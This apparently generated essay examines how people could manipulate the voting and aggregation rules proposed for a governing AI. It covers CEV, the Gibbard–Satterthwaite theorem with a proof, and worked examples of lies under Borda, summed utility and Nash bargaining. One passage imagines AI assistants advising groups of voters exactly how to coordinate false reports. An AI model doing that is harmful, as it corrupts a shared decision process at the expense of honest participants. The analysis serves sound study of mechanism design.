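# Strategic misreporting and manipulation of rules for combining human values in a governing AI

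## What would it mean to lie to an AI that governs by everyone's values?

An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes the values of many people and returns one decision or one ranking of the options. Elections use such rules, and markets do too in a looser sense. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building one into a future AI so powerful that its decisions would shape the life of everyone on Earth. They want this AI to act on the combined values of humanity, whichever company or state builds it.

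*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Seth Baum, 2020) collects the motives for having an AI govern by everyone's values. One is fairness, the view that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Another is abstention, since designers who would rather not settle moral questions can leave them to society. A third is the hope that a group will make better judgments than an individual, though Baum points out that "better" then needs a standard that comes from outside the group.

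If an AI acts on its record of what people value, a person who could falsify her entry might get a world she likes better, at the expense of those who told the truth. Whether she could do this depends on how the AI learns the values of billions of people and combines them into one decision.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum breaks the design of any such system into three choices.

Someone has standing if the rule takes their values into account. The word "everyone" leaves open who should have standing. About a quarter of living humans are under 15, and most democracies do not let them vote. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living. Animals have interests but cannot report them in a survey. If AI systems ever merited standing, they would raise a different problem, because anyone can copy software and the copies could outnumber humans.

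The AI could measure each person's stated values (what they say or vote that they want), revealed values (what their behaviour suggests they want), or extrapolated values (what the AI predicts they would want if they knew more and had reflected longer). These can differ even within one person. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car would save energy if it learned from her survey answers, but hurry if it learned from her driving. Such gaps can be large. Baum cites a 2002 review of 41 studies that measured how steeply people discount future gains and losses. The studies' results ran from −6% (the future counts for slightly more than the present) to infinity (the future counts for nothing), and much of that variation seems to come from the method of measurement.

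Aggregation is the step that combines people's values, and different rules for doing it can put different options first even when the ballots are the same. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, three options and three well-known rules. A rule that awards points for each place in a voter's ranking puts C first. A rule that eliminates the option with the fewest first places, then counts again, puts A first. A rule that compares the options in pairs, and discards the narrowest majority if the majorities form a cycle, puts B first.

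Baum argues that designers cannot leave all this to the AI at the start, even though it would presumably be cleverer than they are. To ask society who should have standing, the AI already needs a list of whom to ask. Similarly, American women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), by Kevin Baum, a different researcher, and Marija Slavkovik, reaches a similar conclusion about current methods of training AI on human judgements. It argues that handing the moral question to a collective only moves it elsewhere, often to where it is harder to see.

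### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for a governing AI relies on extrapolated values. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The proposal is usually called CEV.

Yudkowsky starts with an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense, Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, as distinct from his decision. An AI that gave him box A would follow his words without helping him.

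Most questions are harder than the boxes, so the AI has to predict what people would want after much larger changes. Yudkowsky lists several:

- They "knew more". This is the case of Fred and the diamond.
- They "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might, after another week's thought, see a simple one and prefer it.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.
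- They "had grown up farther together". The prediction should include people's influence on one another, because nobody forms values "alone in a padded cell".

In principle the AI would do this with a detailed model of each mind, perhaps built from a readout of the brain. It would work out what would happen if that mind gained knowledge, had a year to think, or matured for fifty years. Yudkowsky expects only approximate answers in practice. Some wishes will be unpredictable, and some will contradict themselves. Others will be so far from who the person is now that she could not understand them, and he wants the AI to trust those less.

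In "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), "coherent" refers to how people's wishes are combined. The AI acts where extrapolated wishes agree, and Yudkowsky says that this agreement is "not a simple question of a majority vote", since strength of conviction counts as well as numbers. He also wants preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. The essay describes what should raise and lower agreement but gives no formula, so anyone asking how CEV could be gamed first has to fill in part of the rule.

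CEV is only a starting procedure, which Yudkowsky calls an "initial dynamic". Its first task is to find out what procedure people's extrapolated selves would prefer, and it may then rewrite itself or give way to something else. While writing, Yudkowsky changed his mind about the conditions on agreement. He decided they might not belong in the starting procedure, because a rule that demands compromise is very hard to remove by compromise.

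CEV measures extrapolated values and aggregates them by agreement. Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives standing to currently existing humans. The 2004 essay gives two reasons for including all of them: programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and a rule that covers everyone gives people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. Animals are not in the starting group, but the humans' extrapolated wishes could add them in a later round.

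### Other rules for a governing AI

Several rivals to CEV combine values in more familiar ways.

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's aim that AI should "maximize the realization of human preferences". One natural reading of this aim is summed utility, a rule that scores how well each outcome satisfies each person and picks the outcome with the highest total.

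Under a bargaining rule, the AI works out what the affected parties would agree to. For example, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model list the stakeholders and possible actions and simulate a negotiation for mutual benefit.

In a parliament of delegates, representatives of different values or moral theories deliberate, negotiate and vote. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives an example in which utilitarianism has a 40% chance of being correct and so gets 40% of the seats.

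An AI can also simulate voting. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a system that drafts many possible answers to a question, predicts how a representative sample of people would rate each, and returns the winner.

### A profitable lie

The Borda count is an old voting rule that is simple enough to show how a lie works. Each person ranks the options. With four options, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0. The option with the most points wins.

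Suppose an AI uses the Borda count to choose among policies A, B, C and D for three people. Ruth and Sam both rank them A, B, C, D. Tess ranks them B, A, C, D. If all three are honest, A wins. But Tess can make B win by reporting B, C, D, A, which moves A, her real second choice, to the bottom.

| Policy | Points if all are honest | Points if Tess reports B, C, D, A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
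| B | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| C | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| D | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

B, Tess's favourite, now wins. She told the truth about B and lied only about its rival. This is misreporting, which means giving the rule a false account of one's values to get a result one prefers.

A rule is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The Borda count is not strategyproof, as Tess's ballot shows. Strategyproof rules do exist for some narrow questions. Conitzer and colleagues consider three people who rate an AI's answer from 0 to 10, where two give it a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the system takes the average, the third person can report 0 and lower the result from 5 to 4, which is closer to her own view. If it takes the median, the result is 6 whether or not she lies. For voting in general, however, the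 Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every reasonable rule sometimes rewards a lie.

Lying helps only sometimes, so Tess was taking a risk. Suppose Ruth and Sam had ranked the policies A, C, B, D. The same false ballot would then have tied A and C at 6 points each, with B at 5, and Tess might have ended up with C, which she likes less than A. Whether she should expect to gain by lying therefore depends on what she knows or believes about the others. A rule is incentive-compatible if honesty is each person's best choice. Strategyproofness is the strictest form, and weaker forms assume something about people's beliefs.

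Lies can also hurt the whole group. If Ruth and Sam expect Tess's lie and respond by falsely reporting A, C, D, B, then A and C tie on 6 points while B falls to 3. C could now win, even though all three people prefer both A and B to C.

People may not know enough to lie well, and this ignorance may weaken their incentive to misreport. Near the end of his essay, Yudkowsky says he would like his own choices to play some part in the extrapolation, but not in any way clear enough to "tempt me to manipulate my extrapolated vote to childishly chosen ends". That makes obscurity the safeguard. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that it is a good one because designers often cannot guarantee that people will stay ignorant, just as they cannot guarantee a computer's security by keeping its workings secret.

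### Four ways to move the result

Social choice theorists usually reserve the word "manipulation" for lies like Tess's. Baum uses it for any action that moves the rule's result in the actor's favour, so misreporting is only one kind of manipulation. Tess has at least four ways to get policy B.

1. She can misreport, as above.
2. She can change values, her own or someone else's. If she persuades Sam that B really is better than A, so that he ranks the policies as she does, B wins honestly by 8 points to 7.
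3. She can change who is counted. If two more people who share her ranking gain standing, B wins by 13 to 12. Removing opponents can work too. Baum imagines a country that builds an AI to follow the values of all living people, and a rival that responds by killing the country's population.
4. She can change the procedure. Suppose she gets two near-copies of B added to the list of policies, and everybody honestly ranks the copies just below B. With six options a first place earns 5 points, and B beats A by 13 to 12. She could also hack the system or put pressure on its designers.

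Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include moral education, because it changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage, because it changed who could vote. He thinks both were good. So designers cannot fix the problem by forbidding every attempt to influence the result. They need a standard for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, and Baum argues that they cannot take it from society's combined values, because those values are what is in dispute.

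CEV seems to close Tess's route, because an AI that predicted her values from a model of her mind would not need her ballot, and a false one would get her nothing. Reading everyone's present values perfectly would not close the other three routes. Sam's new preference is sincere, the two newcomers really do favour B, and no one lies about the near-copies, so the AI would arrive at the same totals and B would still win. Extrapolation might do more than perfect reading, for instance if Sam would abandon the new preference after a year's reflection. The main question is therefore whether a better way of reading people's values closes only the first route or all four.

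## What does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rule out?

Tess's lie worked because the result of a Borda count depends on where she puts her second choice. A designer may not be able to avoid this weakness by choosing another rule. Vlek (2009) writes in *Allan Gibbard* that Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson guessed in 1961 that no voting procedure could make strategic voting useless. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved them right in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same result in a 1975 paper.

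### The theorem

The theorem is about rules that ask each person to rank the options and then return one option as the winner. It has three conditions:

- The rule is deterministic. The same ballots always give the same single winner, and chance plays no part.
- At least three options can win. For each of them, some set of ballots elects it.
- People may have any ranking of the options, and may report any ranking.

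Under these conditions, a strategyproof rule must be dictatorial (Endriss, 2024, *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*). A dictatorial rule always returns the favourite option of one fixed person, whatever the others report. Such a rule is strategyproof because the dictator gets her favourite by telling the truth and nobody else's ballot affects the result.

The second condition concerns how many options can win, regardless of how many are on the ballot. The theorem does not apply to a rule if the ballot lists a hundred policies but only two of them can ever win.

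### A proof

The proof first shows that a strategyproof rule must be strongly monotonic. It then shows that a strongly monotonic rule with at least three possible winners has a dictator.

Strong monotonicity requires a winning option X to keep winning when people change their ballots, as long as nobody moves X below an option they had ranked it above. The Borda count violates this condition. Tess ranks B first on both her false ballot and her honest one, but B stops winning when she switches from the false ballot to the honest one.

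Endriss shows why a strategyproof rule has to pass. If a rule fails, X wins at first but loses after some changes in which it lost no ground. When these changes are made one person at a time, at some point one person's new ballot changes the winner from X to another option, Y. On that ballot, she prefers either X to Y or Y to X.

- If she prefers X to Y on the new ballot, suppose that the new ballot is her honest one. She would do better to submit the old one, because then X wins.
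- If she prefers Y to X on the new ballot, she also preferred Y to X on the old one, since X lost no ground. Suppose that the old ballot is her honest one. She would do better to submit the new one, because then Y wins.

Either way someone can gain by lying, so the rule is not strategyproof.

The second half follows Reny (2001), *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, which uses a single proof for this theorem and Kenneth Arrow's older one about combining rankings. This half needs two small facts. The first is that C wins if everyone ranks it first, because some set of ballots elects C, and moving C to the top of all of them cannot make it lose. *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls this property unanimity and assumes it from the start. The second is that B cannot win if everyone prefers C to B. If B did win, it would still win after everyone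 moved C to the top, since C was already above B, and this would contradict the first fact.

Now there are three options, and the voters change their ballots one at a time. Everyone starts with the ranking A, C, B, so A wins. Each voter in turn moves B up to second place and then to first. By the end everyone ranks B first and B wins, so the winner changed at some point. Strong monotonicity allows the winner to change only from A to B, and only when a voter moves B above A. The voter whose move changes the winner is the pivot. The first two rows of this table show the ballots just before and just after her move.

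| Ballots | People before the pivot | Pivot | People after the pivot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| 4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |
| 5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | A |
| 6 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A |

The other four rows follow in order.

- Row 3: everyone except the pivot swaps A and C. B is above and below the same options as in row 2, so B still wins.
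- Row 4: the pivot puts A back above B. C cannot win, because it stands exactly as it did in row 3 and would have won there. B cannot win, because it stands exactly as it did in row 1 and would have won there. So A wins.
- Row 5: B and C change places on some ballots, but nobody moves A relative to anything. A still wins.
- Row 6: the people after the pivot put A last. C cannot win, because it would have won in row 5. B cannot win, because everyone prefers C to it. So A wins.

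In row 6 everyone except the pivot ranks A last, and A still wins. A must therefore win whenever the pivot ranks it first, because the other voters can't rank it any lower than they do in row 6. The same argument shows that someone has this power over B and someone has it over C. These must all be the same person, the dictator, because otherwise two people could rank different options first and both options would have to win. With more than three options, the proof has more steps but uses the same ideas.

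### What happens without each condition

Majority vote is strategyproof when there are only two possible winners, because a false ballot just adds a vote for the option the voter likes less. Endriss illustrates the problem with three candidates using a stylised version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where 49% of voters put Bush first, 40% Gore and 11% Nader, and Nader's supporters all preferred Gore to Bush. Bush won on first places, so Nader's supporters had a reason to pretend that Gore was their favourite. Taking Nader off the ballot would have removed that reason, but somebody would have had to decide which candidate to remove. An AI choosing among possible futures starts with far more than two. If it uses people's reports to pick a shortlist of two, the shortlist and the vote together form one rule with more than two possible winners, and the theorem applies to that rule.

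The second way out is to restrict the range of rankings that people can have. The best-known restriction is to single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Preferences about the legal drinking age are a reasonable example. Under this restriction, choosing the median of everyone's favourites is strategyproof. But the guarantee depends on people's actual preferences being single-peaked, and a designer can't secure it by allowing only single-peaked answers on the ballot. Everyone's views on how the world should go seem unlikely to fit along one line.

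Chance gives more room, though less than one might hope. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes two strategyproof lotteries:

- Put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and choose the option that it ranks first. Only the drawn ballot matters, so its owner wants it to be honest.
- Draw two options from a hat and use everyone's ballots to decide between them by majority. A lie can change the result only by giving the liar the one of the pair that she likes less.

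Gibbard calls a scheme unilateral if only one person can affect the result, and duple if only two fixed options can win. He proved that every strategyproof lottery over ranked ballots is a random mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. Strategyproof lotteries therefore include little beyond the two unattractive examples.

Suppose the rule must also never choose an option when everyone ranks some other option above it. With at least three options, the only strategyproof rules left are random dictatorships, which pick a person by lot and choose that person's top-ranked option. A governing AI that used such a rule would let one randomly chosen person decide for the other eight billion.

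A random dictatorship can also waste value. Suppose one person values A at 100, B at 90 and C at 0, and another values C at 100, B at 90 and A at 0. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each person an even chance of 100 or 0, which averages 50, but choosing B would give both of them 90 for certain. Gibbard shows that a strategyproof rule that never wastes value in this way must be an ordinary dictatorship, with no lottery.

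Letting a rule return several winners and leaving the final choice open hardly helps. Endriss reports a theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz about optimists, who judge a set of winners by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. If there are at least three options, each of them can be the only winner, and neither kind of voter ever gains by lying, then the rule has a weaker kind of dictator, someone whose favourite is always among the winners.

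### Behaviour as a ballot

An AI might infer people's values from what they do instead of holding votes. The 1973 paper covers this case too, because Gibbard derived the voting theorem from a more general one.

The general theorem is about game forms, which list the actions open to each person and the outcome that follows from each combination of actions. An action is dominant for someone if it serves her at least as well as any other action, whatever everyone else does. Gibbard calls a game form straightforward if each person has a dominant action whatever her preferences are. His result, as Vlek sets it out, is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial, meaning that one person can force any outcome she likes.

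The result for game forms follows from the voting theorem by a short argument. Suppose a game form is straightforward, and each person has an agent who asks for her ranking and plays the action that is dominant for someone with that ranking. Nobody has any reason to lie to her agent, so the agents and the game form together make a strategyproof voting rule with the same possible outcomes. By the voting theorem, this rule has a dictator.

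For example, suppose a city's AI records where people spend their Saturdays and builds a new park, pool or library, whichever kind of place drew the most visits. Someone who loves libraries may see that the library has no chance. If she prefers the park to the pool, she has reason to spend her Saturdays in the park instead. She hasn't lied, since no way of spending a Saturday is clearly the "honest" one, but her best choice depends on what other people do. The theorem implies that any deterministic method of choosing among the three options from residents' Saturdays will put somebody in this position, unless a single resident's Saturdays can determine the result.

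Vlek notes that the actions in a game form can be whole plans, in which what someone does next depends on what has happened so far. Game forms therefore cover a long conversation with an AI or a year of purchases. They leave out only information that people cannot influence. Anyone who claims that an AI would be immune to manipulation because it reads minds is therefore claiming that people cannot influence what it reads.

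### Why a cleverer AI or a more detailed ballot does not help

The proof depends only on which winner the rule picks for each set of ballots, not on how it computes that winner, so the theorem applies to a highly capable AI just as it does to a person counting votes by hand.

An AI that tries to correct for lies is still open to manipulation, because its guesses about people's true rankings become part of the rule. Suppose Tess reports the ranking B, C, D, A, and the AI guesses that she really means B, A, C, D and counts that instead. Someone who sincerely ranks the options B, C, D, A may then have to report something else to have that ranking counted. The AI could tell the two people apart by other evidence, such as what they have written online. But if people can alter that evidence, altering it becomes one more action in the game form.

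Most of the same limits apply even if people can report how much they care, which would let the AI weigh a strong wish against a weak one. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) allows any finite list of actions, which includes scoring every option from 0 to 100, or to ten decimal places. It also allows lotteries as outcomes and takes account of how strongly people prefer one option to another. The result is nearly the same as in 1977: any straightforward game form is a random mixture of unilateral and duple ones.

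Strength of feeling can still play a small part in the rules that survive. A person picked by the lottery might choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, and her choice would show how much she likes B. But nobody else's feelings count in that branch. In a duple branch, anyone who cares at all does best by pushing as hard as she can for her preferred option. So none of these rules weighs one person's strength of feeling against another's, as summed utility is supposed to do. Rules that charge people for influence avoid the theorem only by assuming that people value money in a particular way, which again restricts what they may want.

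### How often does a lie pay?

The theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain by lying under at least one possible set of ballots, so it allows a rule under which this happens once in a trillion elections. Two later papers put lower bounds on the frequency. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008), in *Elections Can Be Manipulated Often*, considered rules for three options that treat all the options alike. They drew everyone's ranking at random, then had a random voter switch to a random false ranking. If the rule differs from every dictatorship on at least a fraction ε of all possible sets of ballots, the voter gains from the switch with probability at least a constant times ε²/n, where n is the number of voters. Mossel and Rácz (2012), in *A Quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem without Neutrality*, extended this to any number of options and to rules that favour some of them. Their lower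 bound still shrinks only polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow.

These are lower limits, and with eight billion voters the first is tiny. Real people's rankings are also far from random. The results matter more as a reply to the idea, discussed below, that lies are too hard to find.

Groups of voters have a far better chance of manipulating an election than individuals do. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) used surveys from 1968 to 2008 in which Americans rated politicians from 0 to 100. He treated the ratings as honest preferences and created an imaginary election from every possible set of three politicians in each presidential election year's survey, 931 in all. He did the same for larger sets. For each election, he checked whether some group of voters could have changed their ballots to elect someone they all preferred to the original winner.

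| Rule | Share open to manipulation, 3 candidates | Share open to manipulation, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Two-round runoff | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| Hare (repeatedly drop the candidate with fewest first places) | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Minimax (elect the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad) | 28.0% | 56.8% |
| Plurality (most first places) | 28.9% | 69.6% |
| Borda | 55.3% | 92.1% |
| Approval (most voters approving) | 57.8% | 88.2% |
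| Range (highest total score) | 58.7% | 92.8% |
| Coombs (repeatedly drop the candidate with most last places) | 65.7% | 98.5% |

All eight rules can be manipulated, as the theorem implies, but the choice of rule still matters a great deal. Range voting, the closest of the eight to adding up everyone's utility, does badly. The number of options also matters. In a simulation with 99 voters and 30 candidates, one simple kind of lie was enough to change the result in 71.5% of elections under Hare and in practically all elections under Borda, approval, range and plurality. A governing AI would presumably choose among more than 30 options.

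These figures measure a group's opportunity to manipulate the vote, assuming the group knows how everyone else will vote, its members act together, and nobody on the other side responds. Green-Armytage treats how likely people would be to use that opportunity as a separate question.

Manipulation is harder when voters have to coordinate. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, give an example with 94 voters who use the Borda count to choose among A, B and C. If everyone is honest, B wins with 99 points against 96 for A and 87 for C. Seventeen of the voters prefer A to B and B to C, and they can lower B's score by falsely ranking it last. If between four and eight of them do so, their favorite, A, wins. If ten or more do so, their least favorite, C, wins. Unless they can coordinate, each has a reason to lie, because it could help elect A, but also a reason to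 be honest, because lying could help elect C.

This danger does not protect a rule completely. Slinko and White call a strategic vote safe if the voter cannot end up worse off, however many like-minded people cast the same vote. They prove that under every non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible winners, voters sometimes have a safe strategic vote. In their own example, fifteen voters rank the options A, C, B, and B is winning. These voters can safely pretend that C is their favourite, because B is already the worst result for them. If thirteen of them do it, C wins.

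### Are profitable lies too hard to find?

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested a different defence. A profitable lie may not matter if finding it takes too much computing. Endriss notes that this defence fails for most rules. It works in one sense for Hare, where finding a profitable lie is NP-hard. This means that no known method is fast in every case as the number of candidates grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

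NP-hardness is a weak safeguard because it describes the worst cases, and a manipulator needs to solve only the case in front of her. With five options there are only 120 possible rankings to try, and with ten there are 3.6 million, which is little work for a computer that can quickly find the winner for each. When there are too many to try, simple tricks often work. Green-Armytage tested the trick of ranking the preferred challenger first and the current winner last. Averaged over the eight rules, it succeeded in about 95% of the elections that were open to manipulation. Under Hare it succeeded in 67% of them, so Hare is somewhat harder to manipulate this way. For elections with random preferences, the results of Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan and of Mossel and Rácz also suggest that NP-hardness protects little, since a manipulator who keeps trying random lies does not have to search for an astronomically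 long time.

Ignorance, the safeguard in Yudkowsky's essay, probably protects elections better than lack of computing power. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons people may not manipulate even when they could, and quotes a remark that ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". A few formal results also show that limited information can prevent manipulation. For instance, Endriss mentions a rule in which everyone vetoes one option and the option with the fewest vetoes wins. It is strategyproof as long as voters know only who is winning.

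People with capable AI assistants would not be ignorant in this way. An assistant could estimate other people's preferences from public data, simulate the rule and suggest a ballot. If many like-minded people used the same assistant, it could also solve the seventeen voters' problem by advising exactly six of them to lie. A governing AI probably could not rely on its citizens lacking such help, because AI would have to advance a long way before a governing AI could exist.

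### Do people vote strategically?

Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated how many voters behave strategically in Japanese general elections, where the candidate with the most votes in a district wins. Unlike earlier work, they distinguished voting strategically from voting for someone other than one's favourite. A strategic voter considers which candidates have a chance of winning, but she may still vote for her favourite if her favourite has a good chance. By comparing how similar places voted when they faced different local races, Kawai and Watanabe estimated that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic. Only 1.4% to 4.2% of these strategic voters voted for someone other than their favourite.

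Most voters were willing to vote tactically but rarely had occasion to. This, rather than a commitment to honesty, appears to be why few of them cast a false vote. If this holds more widely, the number of lies told to a governing AI would depend mainly on how often its rule made lying worthwhile. The simulations suggest that lying could often be worthwhile with as many options as the AI would have. The stakes would also be much higher than a seat in parliament.

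### Is manipulation bad?

The discussion so far has assumed that manipulation should be prevented. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) makes a two-part case against this assumption, at least for democracies.

First, much manipulation is not dishonest. A Nader supporter who votes for Gore wants Gore to win, given that Nader cannot. She is no more insincere than someone who buys beer because she cannot afford champagne. Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation, and contrast it with voting for one option in order to help another. They prove that under plurality rule, whenever a group can gain by misreporting, it can do so by voting for the option it is trying to elect. This is not true of the Borda count. Tess already had B at the top, and could help it only by misreporting how she ranked the others.

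The second part answers five objections that Satterthwaite raised in his doctoral thesis. He argued that manipulation favours skilled voters, wastes effort on finding out what others want, gives people a reason to hide their preferences, makes politicians' voting records hard to interpret, and makes results unpredictable. Dowding and van Hees reply that most of these are problems of unequal information. People who want to vote strategically have to learn how their voting system works and what their fellow citizens think, which they consider desirable in a democracy. They add that people can have a reason to hide their preferences even when no false ballot would help them. In a two-candidate race, for example, Bush supporters could pretend to back Gore so that real Gore supporters feel safe staying at home. Dowding and van Hees regard unpredictability as perhaps the strongest objection, and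 accept that manipulation may do great harm in some cases.

The argument about sincerity applies quite well to a governing AI. If a designer worries only that people will say one thing while aiming at another, a rule that uses only first choices partly addresses that worry. But the AI then learns very little about what people want, and even the count of first choices may be misleading. This may not matter much in an election, because the ballots are no longer needed once there is a winner. An AI that keeps the ballots as its record of human values and consults them for later decisions, however, would go on acting on the false ones.

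The argument about civic benefits applies less well to a governing AI. Strategic voting teaches people about their neighbours only if they work out the strategy themselves, rather than submitting whatever an assistant recommends. Unequal information, which Dowding and van Hees name as the real problem, would get worse if some people had much better assistants than others. Voters who misjudge an election can also try again at the next one, whereas some decisions people want a governing AI to make could be permanent.

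## How could each rule proposed for a governing AI be gamed by false reports?

Someone can gain by lying in at least some situations under every rule that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers, but which lie works and whom it harms depend on the rule. The examples below assume that the AI learns people's values by asking them and takes their answers as true.

### Summed utility

Suppose an AI asks Ana and Ben each to score three policies, giving 0 to their least favorite and 1 to their favorite. It adds the scores and picks the policy with the highest total.

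| Policy | Ana's true score | Ben's true score | Total if both are honest | Total if Ana gives B a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ana and Ben are both honest, B wins. Ana can get A, her favourite, by pretending that B is as bad as C. By their true scores, she gains 0.4 and Ben loses 0.5, so her lie lowers the total the rule is meant to maximise.

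She could also elect A by scoring B at 0.4 instead of 0, which would keep her true ranking of the policies. An AI that had learned only her ranking from watching her choices could not catch this lie. It would also have to know how strongly she prefers A to B, which is much harder to observe.

Ben can respond by giving A a 0, so that A and B tie at 1 point each. The scores then no longer show how strongly each person feels, which was the reason for asking for them. In a larger population, Ana mainly needs to know which two policies are in contention. She can give 1 to the one she prefers and to anything she likes better, and 0 to everything else.

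Exaggeration would be worse without the limits of 0 and 1, because Ana could give A a million points and Ben could reply with a billion for B. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) mentions two ways to set what the numbers mean. Everyone can report honestly on a common scale, or everyone's worst option can count as 0 and their best as 1. A common scale depends entirely on honesty, since nobody can check whether Ana's 70 means the same as Ben's. The 0-to-1 scale stops Ana from pushing one policy more than one point above another. It also has theoretical support, because *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) proved that adding up scores on this scale is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining preferences.

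Other scales limit exaggeration too. A designer could give each person the same number of points to share out, or adjust each person's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Ana can still get A elected under both by claiming that B is as bad as C.

The 0-to-1 scale also rewards people for understating how bad an option is. Suppose policy D joins the list. Ana thinks D is exactly as bad as C, but Ben thinks it is as far below C as C is below B. Ben's honest scores are now 1 for B, 0.75 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. Putting D at the bottom of his scale has moved his other scores closer together, so A beats B by 1.75 to 1.6, although D never had a chance of winning. Ben can make B win again by claiming that D is no worse than C. People therefore have a reason to hide how much they fear a disaster that seems unlikely to win, and an AI that kept their answers for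 later decisions would underrate that disaster. Dhillon and Mertens accept that scores must depend on the other options in this way if comparisons between people are to rest on preferences alone.

### Nash bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that avoids the problem of scale. It picks the option with the greatest product of people's gains over a fallback, which is what each person gets if there is no agreement. If Ana multiplies all her utilities by a million, every product grows by the same factor and the choice stays the same.

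Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing one unit of something and get nothing if they fail to agree. If Ana's share is x, her utility is √x and Ben's is 1 − x. The rule maximises √x(1 − x), which gives Ana 1/3 and Ben 2/3. If Ana falsely claims her utility is x, the rule maximises x(1 − x) and each of them gets 1/2.

Ana has lied about her attitude to risk. With a utility of √x, she would be as happy with a certain quarter of the unit as with a coin toss for all of it, which makes her risk-averse. The Nash rule gives a risk-averse person less because extra amounts add proportionally less to her utility. If the split starts equal, moving one hundredth of the unit from Ana to Ben lowers her utility by about 1% and raises his by 2%, so the product of their utilities goes up.

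Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the same numbers for a country negotiating its tariffs with the European Union. Each side does best to act as if it did not mind risk, whatever the other side reports. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, had already proved more generally that each of two people does best to report the least risk-averse version of her preferences that the rule allows, and that with a single good this leads to an equal split. Ana can therefore choose her best report without knowing anything about Ben. If both report this way, the AI divides the unit equally, which it could have done without asking them.

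The result depends on Crawford and Varian's assumption that people can report only risk-averse or risk-neutral preferences. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) removes that limit and uses a coin toss for the whole unit when the two reports leave the Nash rule without a suitable set of compromises. Ben can then claim that he needs three quarters of the unit to get half the satisfaction that all of it would give him. The Nash rule gives each person at least half of the utility they claim to get from the whole. So if Ben commits to this claim first, Ana must choose between a quarter and the coin toss, which are equally good to her. If Ana commits first, she can get half, because Ben would rather toss the coin than accept less than half. Any split between these two can also be stable, so the result depends on who commits first rather than on what either of them wants.

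Whether the agreement itself is safe also matters. Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that when an agreement might leave someone worse off than no agreement, a more cautious person can get better terms because she needs compensation for the risk. In a model where each side waits for the other to give in, Martin Osborne found that someone may also gain by seeming more risk-averse than she is. Most agreements about the future of the world would be risky, so people lying to a governing AI would first have to work out whether to seem more or less cautious than they are.

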